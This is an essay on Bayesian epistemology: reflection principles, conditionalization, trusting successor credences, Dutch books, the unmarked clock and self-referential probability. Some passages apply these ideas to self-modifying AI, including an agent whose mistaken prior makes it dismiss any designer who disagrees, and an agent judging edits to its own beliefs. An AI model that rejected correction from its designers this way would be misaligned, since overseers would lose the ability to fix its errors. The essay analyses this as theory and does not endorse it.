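Conditionalizing takes computation, and the proofs don't count its cost. In the market with random prices, a successor that rounded 0.53 up to 0.6 would lose less than a tenth of a cent per ticket. If the rounding saved more than that in computing costs, the agent should accept it. Deliberating longer can be a mistake even when it is free. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information by delaying its decision. If it always follows Good's advice to get free information before deciding, it never acts. Skyrms concludes that an agent has to evaluate its whole strategy of deliberation, including the chance that it never reaches a decision.

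A successor with limited memory can't conditionalize on evidence it has lost. Suppose the patient takes the test twice, with independent errors, and the successor can record only whether at least one result was positive. If it records that at least one was, its best credence is 0.41, whereas a full record would have given it 0.84 after two positive results and 0.12 after one. The agent should still want its successor to conditionalize on whatever it retains, because no other use of that information has a lower expected squared error. Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, regards forgetting as a defect in an agent's beliefs, but one the agent may reasonably accept to avoid other drawbacks.

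The proofs also assume that nobody rewards the agent for its beliefs themselves. This could easily be false for a program whose code others can read. If someone will pay the agent $0.20 for having a credence of 0.9 after a positive result, the payment is worth 0.34 × $0.20 = $0.068 on average. That is more than the $0.058 the agent expects to lose on the $0.70 ticket, so it should accept the replacement rule.

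A false belief can gain an agent accuracy as well as money. *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* discusses a case that Greaves published in 2013. Emily sees a child playing in front of her, while other children in a summerhouse read her mind. If she is certain that no child is in front of her, they will all come out. If she is certain that one is, they will come out only if a die lands on an even number. With ten children in the summerhouse, believing her eyes gives her an expected total squared error of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. The false belief would reduce this to 1, because she would be completely wrong about one child and right about the other ten. Greaves and Wallace's theorem doesn't apply here, since it concerns facts that don't depend on what the agent believes.

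In one of Schwarz's counterexamples to Good, a reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if it expected the agent to look out of the window to check for rain, and $2 in a white box if it did not. The agent gives each prediction probability 0.5 and evaluates acts by what they cause, so it knows that looking can't change the contents of the boxes. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, which has an expected value of $1. If it looks, it will become confident that the predictor foresaw this and take the black box, which it values at only $0.50 before looking. It is therefore better off not checking the weather. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, propose narrower advice than Good's: an agent should look only if this is a way to make its act depend on the answer to a question. Looking out of the window fails this condition, because the agent would then take the black box whether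 or not it was raining.

### Mistaken priors that endorse themselves

In every calculation so far, the agent has judged the replacement by its own present probabilities. An agent with different probabilities could approve of its own rule just as firmly. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky gives that name to any property of a self-modifying AI that could take several values, where an AI with any one of them would want to keep it. His main example is goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want the killings that would follow. An AI that wanted only paperclips would likewise choose to go on wanting paperclips. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to correct faults such as losing to humans at poker, but not faults in properties of this kind. He counts priors, the credences an agent starts from, among these properties,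 because a Bayesian agent wants its copies to have its own prior or an updated version of it.

Suppose a second agent has the infection test backwards. It is certain that the test comes out positive for 20% of infected patients and 90% of healthy ones. Like the first agent, it starts with credence 0.2 in infection. When it conditionalizes, a positive result lowers its credence to about 0.05 and a negative one raises it to about 0.67. With tickets at $0.40, it buys after negative results and expects to gain 0.16 − 0.24 × 0.40 = $0.064. It would refuse the first agent's rule of buying after positive results, because it expects that rule to lose $0.264. But if the first agent has the rates right, the second one loses $0.244 on average, even though it is coherent, satisfies Reflection and approves of the way it learns.

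Experience can't correct this agent. If it later learns that nearly all the infected patients had tested positive, it will attribute this to chance, because conditionalizing never raises a probability of zero. Agreement over time also preserves the mistake, because an agent that is certain of something now must be certain that it will remain certain.

A less dogmatic agent would recover quickly. If it initially gave the correct rates a probability of one in a million, then after seeing ten infected patients all test positive, it would consider the correct rates more than three times as probable as the reversed ones. Evidence can therefore correct many bad priors without self-modification, and Yudkowsky's point matters most for the mistakes that evidence can't correct. One of his examples is vulnerability to Pascal's mugging, in which an agent gives its money to anyone who promises a large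 enough reward, because its prior doesn't make the reward improbable enough to offset its size.

In the comments on Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, a copy of the same article, one commenter argues that designers need not find the right prior in advance, because they could build a system that defers to human judgement and adopts whatever prior people would endorse on reflection. Someone objects in reply that the system would still have to predict what people would endorse, and that its predictions could fail in the same unusual cases. Deference looks easier than getting every prior right, but it requires a prior that leaves room for correction. The agent with the reversed rates lacks such a prior, because it is certain that any designer who disagrees with it about the test is wrong.

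## When an agent should distrust its future probabilities

An agent that allows for corrections to its credences must also allow for changes that would make them worse. Critics of Reflection have described agents that can foresee such a change and would be foolish to adopt the later credence in advance.

### Counterexamples to Reflection

In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose that an agent now gives a probability of 0.001 to being able to fly this way and is certain that it will take LSQ this afternoon. The agent is therefore certain that its credence this evening will be 0.99, so Reflection requires its credence to be 0.99 now. But taking LSQ is no evidence that the agent can fly. The premise that the agent will conditionalize on true evidence fails here, and as Briggs points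 out, it fails however the drug works. LSQ might push the agent's credence above what its evidence supports, or it might make the agent believe something false that would justify the credence if it were true, such as that God has just announced that the agent can fly.

William Talbott's example from the same year drops the assumption that the agent will keep its memories. An agent is eating spaghetti and is almost certain of it. It expects to forget this dinner and to remember only that it eats spaghetti one night in ten, so its later credence that it ate spaghetti tonight will be 0.10. Reflection requires the agent to have that credence now, while it is still eating the spaghetti.

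An agent can have the same problem without losing any memory. In an example by Frank Arntzenius, monks escort a traveler to Shangri-La through the mountains if a fair coin lands heads and by sea if it lands tails. After a sea journey, they would replace the traveler's memories of it with memories of the mountains. A traveler on the mountain path is certain of the route, but on arrival will have a credence of only 1/2 in having taken it, because the traveler's memories, though genuine, would be the same after a sea journey.

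Sleeping Beauty loses track of time in an experiment where researchers wake her once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Her credence in heads is 1/2 before she falls asleep, and Halpern sets out the philosopher Adam Elga's argument that it should be 1/3 when she wakes. It could then be Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. If she learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, and if she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely. All three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and only one of them has heads. The drop is much larger in a variant that Halpern describes, where the coin has a 0.99 chance of landing heads but the researchers wake her 9,900 times if it lands tails. By Elga's reasoning, her credence in heads falls from 99% before she sleeps to about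 1% when she wakes.

The same problem can arise without memory loss. Halpern considers an agent that forgets nothing but can't sense time passing, in an experiment that lasts one round after heads and two after tails. This agent also can't tell the three possible moments apart. The premise that the evidence comes from a partition fails, because after tails "it is Monday" and "it is Tuesday" are both true at some point in the same experiment.

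Like the forgetful coin tosser, the LSQ taker is open to a Dutch book, but the error is in its evening credence. Raising its morning credence to match would make that credence wrong too.

### Qualified and Distorted Reflection

Briggs keeps the formula P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r but restricts it to agents that are certain of two things:

1. They will conditionalize, so their later credence in A given each possible piece of evidence will match their present one.
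2. Whatever they come to accept as evidence will be true.

The proof of this principle, called Qualified Reflection, also assumes that the agent knows its present credences, accepts conditionalization as the right rule, and will get its evidence from a partition. Sleeping Beauty falls outside the principle because her evidence does not come from a partition. The LSQ taker violates condition 1 or 2, depending on how the drug works, and the diner and the traveler violate condition 1.

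Few agents can be certain of either condition, so Briggs adds a corrected formula, Distorted Reflection:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D.

D is the average amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the credence its evidence will support, supposing its later credence is r. D is negative if the agent expects r to be too low.

D is small in Patrick Maher's example of a magician. An agent is 90% certain that its friend Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and otherwise Persi will guess. Persi is so persuasive that the agent will be certain of whatever he tells it. If he reports heads, the agent's credence in heads should be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, but it will be 1, so D is 0.05. The agent should now be 95% confident in heads if it supposes that it will later be certain of heads.

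For LSQ, D depends on how likely the agent is to take the drug compared with how likely it is to get good evidence of flight. Suppose the agent has a 0.5 chance of taking the drug and a 0.001 chance of hearing a real announcement from God, which would justify a credence of 0.99. The drug would make it believe in the announcement even if there had been none. A later credence of 0.99 would then almost always come from the drug, so D is about 0.987 and the corrected credence is 0.003. If taking the drug were as improbable as the announcement, D would be about 0.494 and the corrected credence about 0.496.

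Briggs rejects some supposed counterexamples to Reflection, including one based on a case by Luc Bovens. A scientist at a small-town university has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but she knows that most scientists in her position rightly come to doubt their discoveries after three months. Reflection applies because she expects to learn true things and respond to them properly, so she should lower her credence now rather than wait for the contrary evidence. If she gives probability 0.8 to a later credence of 0.01 and probability 0.2 to one of 0.95, her credence today should be 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.198.

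Distorted Reflection follows from the probability axioms alone, so every coherent agent satisfies it. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which also breaks a hard-to-estimate probability into easier parts. An agent can't use the formula to find out which of its future credences to distrust, because it needs an opinion about that to calculate D. D can also be zero for an agent that expects to reason badly but has no idea in which direction it will err, in which case the agent satisfies Reflection by a kind of luck.

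### Does the Dutch book for conditionalization survive?

If the Dutch book for Reflection doesn't show that agents must obey Reflection, the similar Dutch book for conditionalization may not show that agents must conditionalize. Briggs tries to separate the two arguments by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. An agent is incoherent if its beliefs can't all be true together. It is self-doubting if it suspects itself of incoherence, and it can be reasonable to do so.

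Briggs tests whether a Dutch book exposes incoherence or self-doubt by holding the agent's actual bets fixed and asking what they would have paid in other possible worlds. The agent with credences of 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation loses $5 in every possible world, so it is incoherent. The earlier Dutch book against Reflection had three bets and cost the agent $4 in every case. Suppose the agent's later credence is not 0.5, so it makes only the two early bets. Those bets would have won $46 in a possible world where its later credence was 0.5 and A was true. The agent would have made the third bet in that world and lost its winnings, but the test includes only the bets it actually made. Since these don't lose in every possible world, the Dutch book exposes self-doubt.

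The Dutch book for conditionalization has the same structure, with "the agent learns E" in place of "the later credence is r". Briggs avoids the same verdict by assuming that the agent can't mistake its evidence. If the agent learned E, the test covers only worlds where E is true, and the agent loses in all of them. The distinction depends on holding the agent's evidence fixed while letting its later credence vary, and a critic could ask why evidence and credence should be treated differently.

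Anna Mahtani rejects the test in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* (2012), arguing that it sets too demanding a standard for coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. She concludes that we should reject all Dutch book arguments that use bets made at different times, including the one for conditionalization. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2014), she proposes another test, under which a set of bets is a real Dutch book only if the agent loses money however we reinterpret the non-logical words in the sentences being bet on. This blocks the argument for Reflection and leaves open the one for conditionalization. Joel Pust replies in *Dutch Books and Logical Form* that the new test fails to support some highly plausible requirements of coherence and doesn't block the argument for Reflection.

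Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, has a simpler objection. The bookmaker offers the third bet only if the agent's later credence is 0.5, so he has to know what that credence is. If he wrongly thinks it is something else, he won't offer the bet, and the agent keeps its $46 if A is true, so the loss is not certain. An agent that doesn't conditionalize, by contrast, faces a sure loss even when nobody has infallible knowledge of its credences. This distinction seems firmer than Briggs's, although it would be weaker for a program whose credences a bookmaker could read directly. Rescorla leaves open whether the Dutch book for conditionalization succeeds as an argument. The case for conditionalization doesn't depend on it, because the proofs from expected utility and expected accuracy don't use bets at different times.

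### The unmarked clock

Like Roush, Rescorla denies that a rational agent must know its own credences. Agents can also be unsure what their credences *should* be. *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (Elga 2013) shows that this uncertainty causes trouble even for an agent that reasons perfectly.

Someone glances at an unmarked clock whose minute hand moves in one-minute jumps. The clock reads 12:17. The viewer's eyesight is good enough to justify 99% confidence that the time is within a minute of 12:17, but not to tell 12:16, 12:17 and 12:18 apart. The viewer should therefore give each of these times a credence of 0.33. If the clock had read 12:18, the viewer should instead have given 0.33 to each of 12:17, 12:18 and 12:19.

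Let H be the statement that the time is 12:16, 12:17 or 12:18. The viewer has a credence of 0.99 in H, which is right if the time is exactly 12:17. If the time is 12:16 or 12:18, the right credence is about 0.66. The viewer knows all this, and so thinks that 0.99 is certainly not too low and probably too high. It is hard to see what else the viewer should believe, although this sounds irrational.

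The rule that makes it sound irrational is a version of Reflection for the credences one ought to have now. If P is the agent's credence function and P′ is one that might be ideal for it, the rule is

P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H).

This makes the agent's credence a weighted average of the credences that might be ideal. Elga's replacement is

P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H | P′ is ideal).

| Time | Viewer's credence in this time | Credence in H if this is the time: simple rule | Credence in H if this is the time: Elga's rule |
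| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12:16 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 12:17 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 12:18 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Any other | 0.01 | 0.33 or less | 0 |
| Weighted average | | about 0.76 | 0.99 |

The simple rule would lower the viewer's credence in H to about 0.76, although the viewer's eyesight supports 0.99. Elga's rule gives the right answer because supposing that a particular credence function is ideal can provide information. Each credence function here is ideal at only one time, so supposing that the one for 12:18 is ideal amounts to supposing that the time is 12:18. Someone with that credence function doesn't know that the time is 12:18, but would be certain of H on learning it.

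Elga contrasts the viewer with Pangloss, who is 99% confident that peace talks will succeed and knows that he is often too optimistic and never too pessimistic. Like the viewer, Pangloss thinks his credence is probably too high and certainly not too low. But supposing that the right credence is 0.66 gives him no special information about the talks, so his credence on that supposition should be about 0.66. Because he is still almost certain of success, he is irrational on Elga's rule too.

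The simple rule also has a problem that doesn't involve clocks. If H is the statement "P′ is ideal", the left side of the rule is P(P′ is ideal | P′ is ideal), which is 1, so the right side, P′(P′ is ideal), must also be 1. Under this rule, then, credences can be ideal only if they include certainty that they are ideal. Elga thinks this is too much to ask. In his example, ground control warns a pilot of a 99% chance that his air will soon run low on oxygen, which would impair his reasoning without his noticing. His air stays normal and he reasons perfectly, but he would be overconfident if he were certain that he was reasoning perfectly.

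The same proof applies to an agent's later self. If H is "my later credences are P′", Reflection implies that a later self with those credences must be certain that it has them. The clock viewer isn't certain of their own credences, even if they always have the ideal ones and know it, because the ideal credences depend on the time and the viewer is unsure of the time.

McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects that ideal agents make random errors but not systematic ones, and that Christensen and Elga ignore this when they use the clock against the simple rule. But the proof needs only one agent that is rightly unsure what it should believe, so a defender of the rule would also have to show that the pilot is not such an agent.

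### Trusting a later self that is unsure of itself

Elga's rule avoids the contradiction, but Dorst and colleagues show that it is too weak to determine whom an agent should trust. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.5 to each of two possible worlds, a and b, and is considering two successors. One, the hesitant successor, is the example Dorst and colleagues used to show that an agent can trust a later self while violating Reflection. The other, the backward successor, always gives the wrong world the higher probability.

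| True world | Present credence in a | Hesitant successor's credence in a | Backward successor's credence in a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

Neither successor is certain of its own credences, because they depend on which world it is in. The present agent can satisfy Elga's rule with either successor. If the agent supposes that the successor has the credences it would have in world a, the agent becomes certain of a, and so would the successor if it learned the same thing. But the backward successor would lose every even-money bet on which world is actual. The averaged form of Reflection is an even worse guide here, because the backward successor passes and the hesitant one fails.

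Dorst and colleagues propose that an agent defers to a successor if, for every decision, it would rather let the successor's credences settle the matter than decide now using its own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For every uncertain quantity X and every number t,

E₀(X | E₁(X) ≥ t) ≥ t,

where E₀ and E₁ are the present and later expected values. On the supposition that the later estimate of X is at least t, the present estimate must be at least t too. The hesitant successor passes. On the supposition that its credence in a is at least 0.9, the present agent is certain of a. The backward successor fails, because on the supposition that its credence in a is at least 0.8, the present agent is certain that a is false. The inequality leaves room for a successor that doesn't know its own credences. Learning that its estimate was high might raise the estimate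 further, but this wouldn't take it back below t.

The condition has to cover quantities as well as statements. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possible worlds, in which an agent meets the condition for every statement, even conditional on other statements. A gamble pays 29 in the first world and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The agent's present credences in these worlds are 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so it expects to lose 0.26. But its later self will accept the gamble in every world, expecting to gain 6.9 in the first, 0.3 in the second and 0.6 in the third.

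Total Trust also protects an agent from Dutch books, provided that each bet has fixed terms. A bookmaker who varies the price with the successor's credence can still exploit an agent that trusts the hesitant successor. The agent sells him a ticket that pays $1 if a is true for $0.50, and pays him $0.55 for a promise to pay a dollar amount equal to the successor's credence in a. The successor then uses that payment to buy the ticket back, and the agent loses $0.05. Dorst and colleagues doubt that this kind of loss shows irrationality, because the successor faces a different bet in each world.

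A successor can deserve trust on some questions even though Briggs's formula would correct it, as with the timid successor in the infection test. The blog post *Local Trust* gives the example of a slightly overconfident weather forecaster. Learning that her credence in rain is 75% would move yours only to 70%, so D is 0.05, but you would still let her decide on any bet about rain.

### Telling learning from corruption

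Spohn generalizes Reflection to cover changes that an agent regards as losses. When the later credences are better, the earlier self should defer to them, as van Fraassen proposed. When they are worse, the later self should defer to the earlier one:

P₁(A | the earlier credences were p) = p(A).

An agent should ignore future credences that it expects to be worse than its current ones. At dinner, the spaghetti eater should stay almost certain of what is on its plate. Once it has forgotten the dinner, its credence falls to 0.10, but it should become almost certain again if it finds a reliable record of what it believed at the time. Without a record, its credence should be the average of the credences it might have had at dinner, weighted by how likely it now thinks each one was. If it would have been certain at dinner whether it was eating spaghetti, this average is 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.10.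 Spohn confines the backward principle to statements about the outside world because applying it to statements about the agent's own credences would imply, absurdly, that the earlier self could foresee its inferior later credences with certainty.

The agent itself decides which of its states is better. Spohn thinks it can always do this for a single change, because beliefs have only one standard, the truth, and an agent that was indifferent to a change would have to regard it as arbitrary. But some changes combine gains and losses, as when someone learns of a meeting with the president on Friday and simultaneously forgets an earlier agreement to meet the vice president at that time. Spohn suggests treating these as two successive changes, but has no general solution for an agent that first loses something and then learns. Such an agent needs to work out what it would have believed if it had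 learned without the loss. A pilot who reads his instruments while short of oxygen has the same problem. Spohn grants that Briggs's formula may be correct for such cases, but objects that it handles both changes at once.

In one of Briggs's cases, an agnostic is considering a PhD at William James University, where all the professors think that people may choose what to believe. The agnostic expects to have a credence of 0.90 in God's existence after studying there. If the program would ruin the student's standards of evidence, the future credence is no reason to change the present one. If it would teach the student to notice a kind of evidence that agnostics miss, Reflection applies, and the student's present credence, supposing the later one will be 0.90, should also be 0.90. If the program would do some of each, the right figure would lie between the original credence and 0.90.

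An agent that can edit itself must make the same judgement about every edit that affects its beliefs. The later credence is 0.90 on every reading of the case, so the agent can't use it to decide. Briggs's test is whether the agent will conditionalize on true evidence. Dorst and colleagues count a change as genuine learning if the present agent would leave every decision to the later one. Their test uses the agent's present credences, so the agent that has the infection test's rates backwards would reject a successor that has them right.

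Judging an edit afterwards isn't safer. Spohn observes that people who claim to have had an epiphany feel they are in a better position than before, and an edit could leave an agent with the same feeling. A record of its old credences would help an agent that knew it had forgotten something, but not one that now considered those credences inferior, because under Spohn's principle it should keep the new ones.

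## Statements about the probability they themselves receive

An agent with a sufficiently expressive language can be unable to know its own credences, even if it takes no drugs and forgets nothing. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) introduces the problem with an example adapted from Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, and her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. She can't hide how confident she is, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 0.5. If she knows this and is 80% confident, she can work out that she won't be promoted, but if she then lowers her credence to 20%, she can work out that she will.

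Elga and the philosopher Andy Egan responded to such cases by arguing that a rational agent should never believe that its own opinions are a guide to what is false. On their view, Alice should doubt what she has heard about her boss. But it follows from arithmetic alone that some sentences behave like Alice's promotion, and an agent can't doubt that they do without doubting arithmetic.

### How a sentence can refer to itself

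The language of arithmetic has names for numbers but not for sentences. Logicians therefore give every sentence a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Operations on sentences, such as replacing one symbol with another, then become calculations. If the language also has a symbol P for an agent's probabilities, we can write "the sentence with code number n has probability below 0.5".

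The diagonal lemma states that for any property the language can express, there is a sentence D for which we can prove, from the axioms of arithmetic, that D is true exactly if D's own code number has the property. D doesn't contain its code number written out. It contains a recipe for calculating it:

1. Let sub(m, n) be the code number of the sentence we get by taking the formula with code number m and writing the number n in place of x.
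2. Take the formula "the sentence with code number sub(x, x) has probability below 0.5", and call its code number k.
3. Write k in place of x. The result is "the sentence with code number sub(k, k) has probability below 0.5". Call this sentence G.
4. By definition, sub(k, k) is the code number of the sentence we get by writing k in place of x in formula k. That sentence is G.

G is therefore true exactly if the probability of G is below 0.5.

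### Why exact self-knowledge is impossible

Suppose that P is coherent and gives probability 1 to everything we can prove from arithmetic. Suppose also that whenever P(A) = r, P gives probability 1 to the statement "P(A) = r". There are two possibilities for G.

- If P(G) is 0.5 or more, P gives probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is 0.5 or more. That statement is equivalent to "not G", so P(not G) = 1. By coherence P(G) = 0, which is less than 0.5.
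- If P(G) is below 0.5, P gives probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is below 0.5. That statement is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which is not below 0.5.

Both cases end in a contradiction, so no coherent function has exact self-knowledge.

The problem remains even if the agent doesn't have to be certain of its own credences. Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, points out that a version by the philosopher Michael Caie requires only that the agent give more than 0.5 to the truth about whether its credence is above or below 0.5. A coherent agent can't do even this for G. If its credence in G is 0.3, it also gives 0.3 to the true statement that its credence is below 0.5. If its credence is 0.8, it gives 0.8 to that statement, which is now false, and so only 0.2 to the truth.

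The agent may still be nearly right about its own credence. If its credence in G is exactly 0.5, it could be certain that this credence is between 0.499 and 0.501 and unsure only whether it is below 0.5. A probability function that Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues described in 2013 uses this leeway. The credences of logical inductors, which are computable reasoners, also settle near the threshold.

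### The liar and Tarski's theorem

G resembles the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". If every sentence is true exactly when what it states is the case, then the liar sentence is true exactly when it is not true. Alfred Tarski used this reasoning to prove that a language with arithmetic and classical logic can't define truth for its own sentences.

Probability is less troublesome than truth. An agent's credence in G determines whether G is true. For example, G is true if the credence is 0.3 and false if it is 0.8. A language can therefore contain a symbol that correctly describes a coherent probability function over all its own sentences. We get a contradiction only if we also require the function to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own values.

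*Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) compares truth and probability using two principles. Factivity for truth is the principle that if A is true, then A. For probability, it becomes "if P(A) = 1, then A". Necessitation allows anyone who has proved A to conclude that A is true or, for probability, that P(A) = 1. Together, the two principles lead to a contradiction. Factivity is very hard to give up for truth, but not for probability, since an agent can be certain of something false.

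### Caie's case for incoherent credences

In 2013 Caie argued that coherence might be the principle to give up. One of his arguments starts from the premise that a rational agent could be right, in the weak sense above, about which side of 0.5 its credences are on. No coherent agent can be right about this for G, so a rational agent could be incoherent. Roush's claim that rational agents may be ignorant of their own credences doesn't refute the first premise, because Caie only needs it to be possible for a rational agent to have this self-knowledge. A defender of coherence has to deny that this is possible, at least for sentences like G.

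Caie's other argument starts from accuracy:

1. An agent should have the most accurate credences it can.
2. Its credence in G determines whether G is true.
3. It should therefore judge each set of credences by how accurate they would be if it had them.
4. By this standard, the most accurate credences in G and "not G" are incoherent.

We can check the last step with squared error.

| Credence in G | Credence in "not G" | G would be | Total squared error |
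| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | true | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 |

No other pair has as small an error as the last one, whose credences add up to 1.5. By the usual accuracy argument for coherence, the first row would be better than the last, because 0.25 and 0.75 have a smaller error whichever truth value we hold fixed. If G is false, the error is 0.125 for the first row and 0.25 for the last, and if G is true, it is 1.125 for the first and 1.25 for the last. But an agent that moved from the last row to the first would make G true and raise its error from 0.25 to 1.125.

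Campbell-Moore replied in 2015 and developed the reply in her thesis, mostly by working out the consequences of premise 3. The premise can require an agent to give credence 0.5 to G and 0 to "G or G". It can even favor negative credences. For example, a sentence might be true exactly if the agent's credence in it is above −0.25 and below 0.5. A credence of −0.25 then has a squared error of 0.0625, while any credence between 0 and 1 has a squared error of at least 0.25. We could simply prohibit negative credences, but then accuracy would no longer be the justification.

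The best credences also depend on how we measure error. Campbell-Moore constructs a sentence that is true exactly if either the agent's credence in it is at most 0.5, or that credence is at most 0.6 and the agent's credence in the sentence's negation is at least 0.2. Credences of 0.6 in the sentence and 0.2 in its negation minimize squared error, while credences of 0.5 and 0 minimize absolute error. Absolute error here corresponds to the average loss a bookmaker could guarantee, so the squared-error version of Caie's standard conflicts with a Dutch book version.

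Giving up coherence doesn't reliably restore self-knowledge either. If we change "below 0.5" in G to "at most 0.5", the best credence in the new sentence is 0.5, which makes it true. So the agent gives only 0.5 to the true statement that its credence is at most 0.5. According to the abstract of the reply on PhilPeople, Campbell-Moore concludes that coherence does not cause the failure of self-knowledge. I think this weakens Caie's case considerably, since his two arguments recommend different credences for the new sentence.

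Betting doesn't help the agent choose a credence in G either, because a bookmaker who knows the agent's credence can always win if the agent trades at it. Suppose they trade a ticket that pays $1 if G is true. If the agent's credence is 0.5 or above, G is false, and the agent loses the $0.50 or more it paid for the ticket. If the credence is below 0.5, G is true, and the agent sells the ticket for less than $0.50 and has to pay out $1. Campbell-Moore concludes that an agent shouldn't bet at its credences in such cases.

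The philosophers Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein reject premise 3. They argue that credences should fit the world, and that an agent shouldn't choose credences because adopting them would make the world fit them. Caie's agent is like Emily in Greaves's example, who could gain accuracy by adopting a false belief.

Rejecting premise 3 still leaves the agent without a good credence in G. If its credence is 1/3, G is true, so it should regard 1 as the most accurate credence. But if it moves to 1, G becomes false and 0 becomes the most accurate credence, and moving to 0 makes G true again. If the agent instead calculates expected accuracy from its own probabilities, any coherent credences it has will come out as the most accurate. Campbell-Moore objects that this test is too easy to pass. In her example, Sophie is certain that a coin landed tails and equally certain that her credence in heads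 is 1, yet she passes because her credences are coherent.

### Levels and undetermined probabilities

We can avoid the problem by using a language in which G can't be written. Following Tarski's response to the liar paradox, we can start with a language that has no probability symbol, add one that applies only to sentences of that language, then add another for sentences containing the first, and so on. No symbol applies to a sentence that contains it. Alternatively, we can treat "it is at least 50% probable that" as an operator, which goes in front of a sentence as "not" does and needs no code numbers.

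Banning self-reference excludes useful generalizations, such as "all tautologies have probability 1" or "Chris is unsure of something". It also makes some ordinary remarks hard to classify. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, imagines a candidate called Smith who announces that he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister says today. If Smith wins, he has unwittingly described his credence in his own remark, so whether the ban applies to it depends on the election result.

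Campbell-Moore allows self-reference but leaves some probability statements undetermined. She adapts Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which evaluates sentences in stages. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn with equal numbers of yellow, blue and red balls, and tells the agent only that it isn't yellow. The first stage settles ordinary statements, such as "the ball is blue", for each possible ball. The second stage settles that the agent's credence in this statement is 0.5, and the third settles that the agent is certain it has that credence. Later stages never reverse earlier results, and the process eventually reaches a fixed point, where further stages add nothing.

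This process never settles G, because it could do so only if G were already settled. Other sentences may be settled in some possible worlds but not in others. Suppose A is true in worlds with a total probability of 1/3, false in worlds with another 1/3, and unsettled in the rest. Then "P(A) is at least 0.3" is true, "P(A) is at least 0.7" is false, and "P(A) is at least 0.5" is unsettled. A therefore has a range of probabilities from 1/3 to 2/3, while G's range is 0 to 1.

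The agent keeps a modified form of self-knowledge. If the process settles whether P(A) is at least r, the agent is certain of the answer. The process doesn't settle this for G, so the earlier proof doesn't apply. But "G or not G" also remains unsettled, and its lowest probability is 0 even though it is a logical truth. A variant in the thesis represents the agent's state by a set of coherent functions, each of which gives "G or not G" probability 1, but the agent still has no single credence in G. A third approach, the revision theory, produces an endless sequence of single coherent functions, with no clear reason to call any one correct.

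Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, recommends suspending judgment on such sentences. Suspending judgment seems the natural reaction to G, but it fits more easily into a theory of all-or-nothing belief than into one that assigns every sentence a probability.

### Axioms for unrestricted probability

Cieśliński and colleagues keep both classical logic and single numerical probabilities. Their basic system, RKf, has axioms close to the usual ones for finitely many possibilities, together with Necessitation. If we can prove a sentence in the system, we may conclude that its probability is 1, even if the sentence is itself about probabilities. They leave out Factivity. RKf is consistent, and all its theorems are true on an ordinary interpretation of arithmetic. But it leaves little room for principles of self-knowledge:

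| Principle | Can we add it to RKf as an axiom? |
| --- | --- |
| If P(A) = 1, then P("P(A) = 1") = 1 | No |
| If P(A) < 1, then P("P(A) < 1") = 1 | No |
| If P("P(A) < 1") = 1, then P(A) < 1 | No |
| If P("P(A) = 1") = 1, then P(A) = 1 | Yes |

To see why the first principle fails, let L be a sentence that is true exactly if P(L) is below 1. If P(L) were 1, the principle would make the agent certain that P(L) = 1, and therefore certain of "not L" as well as L, which is incoherent. So P(L) must be below 1, which makes L true. This proves L, so Necessitation gives P(L) = 1, a contradiction. The last step works only because the principle is an axiom, which lets us use it in proofs. Cieśliński and colleagues note that the argument doesn't rule out a probability function that satisfies the principle when the principle isn't an axiom.

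Similarly, necessitation gives probability 1 to each theorem separately, but no consistent extension of RKf can prove the general statement that all its theorems have probability 1.

Campbell-Moore's axioms, which include a symbol for truth, do the opposite, keeping Factivity for truth and giving up Necessitation. For example, "G or not G" is a theorem because the system's logic is classical, but we can't conclude that it is true in the sense of the staged construction.

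Cieśliński and colleagues also consider a stronger system, which requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the first n numbers has it. This system is consistent but ω-inconsistent, meaning that for some property, it proves that some number has the property and also proves, for each particular number, that the number doesn't have it. They consider this almost as bad as a contradiction and reject the system.

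### What becomes of Reflection

Reflection also fails for sentences about later credences. Let G₁ be a sentence that is true exactly if tomorrow's credence in G₁ is below 0.5. Given that tomorrow's credence will be 0.3, G₁ is true, so today's conditional credence in it is 1, but Reflection requires 0.3. Given that tomorrow's credence will be 0.8, G₁ is false, so today's conditional credence is 0. The same mismatch arises for every value, so a coherent agent violates Reflection whenever it gives positive probability to any exact value of its later credence. Van Fraassen's precaution of fixing in advance which statements the principle covers would exclude G₁.

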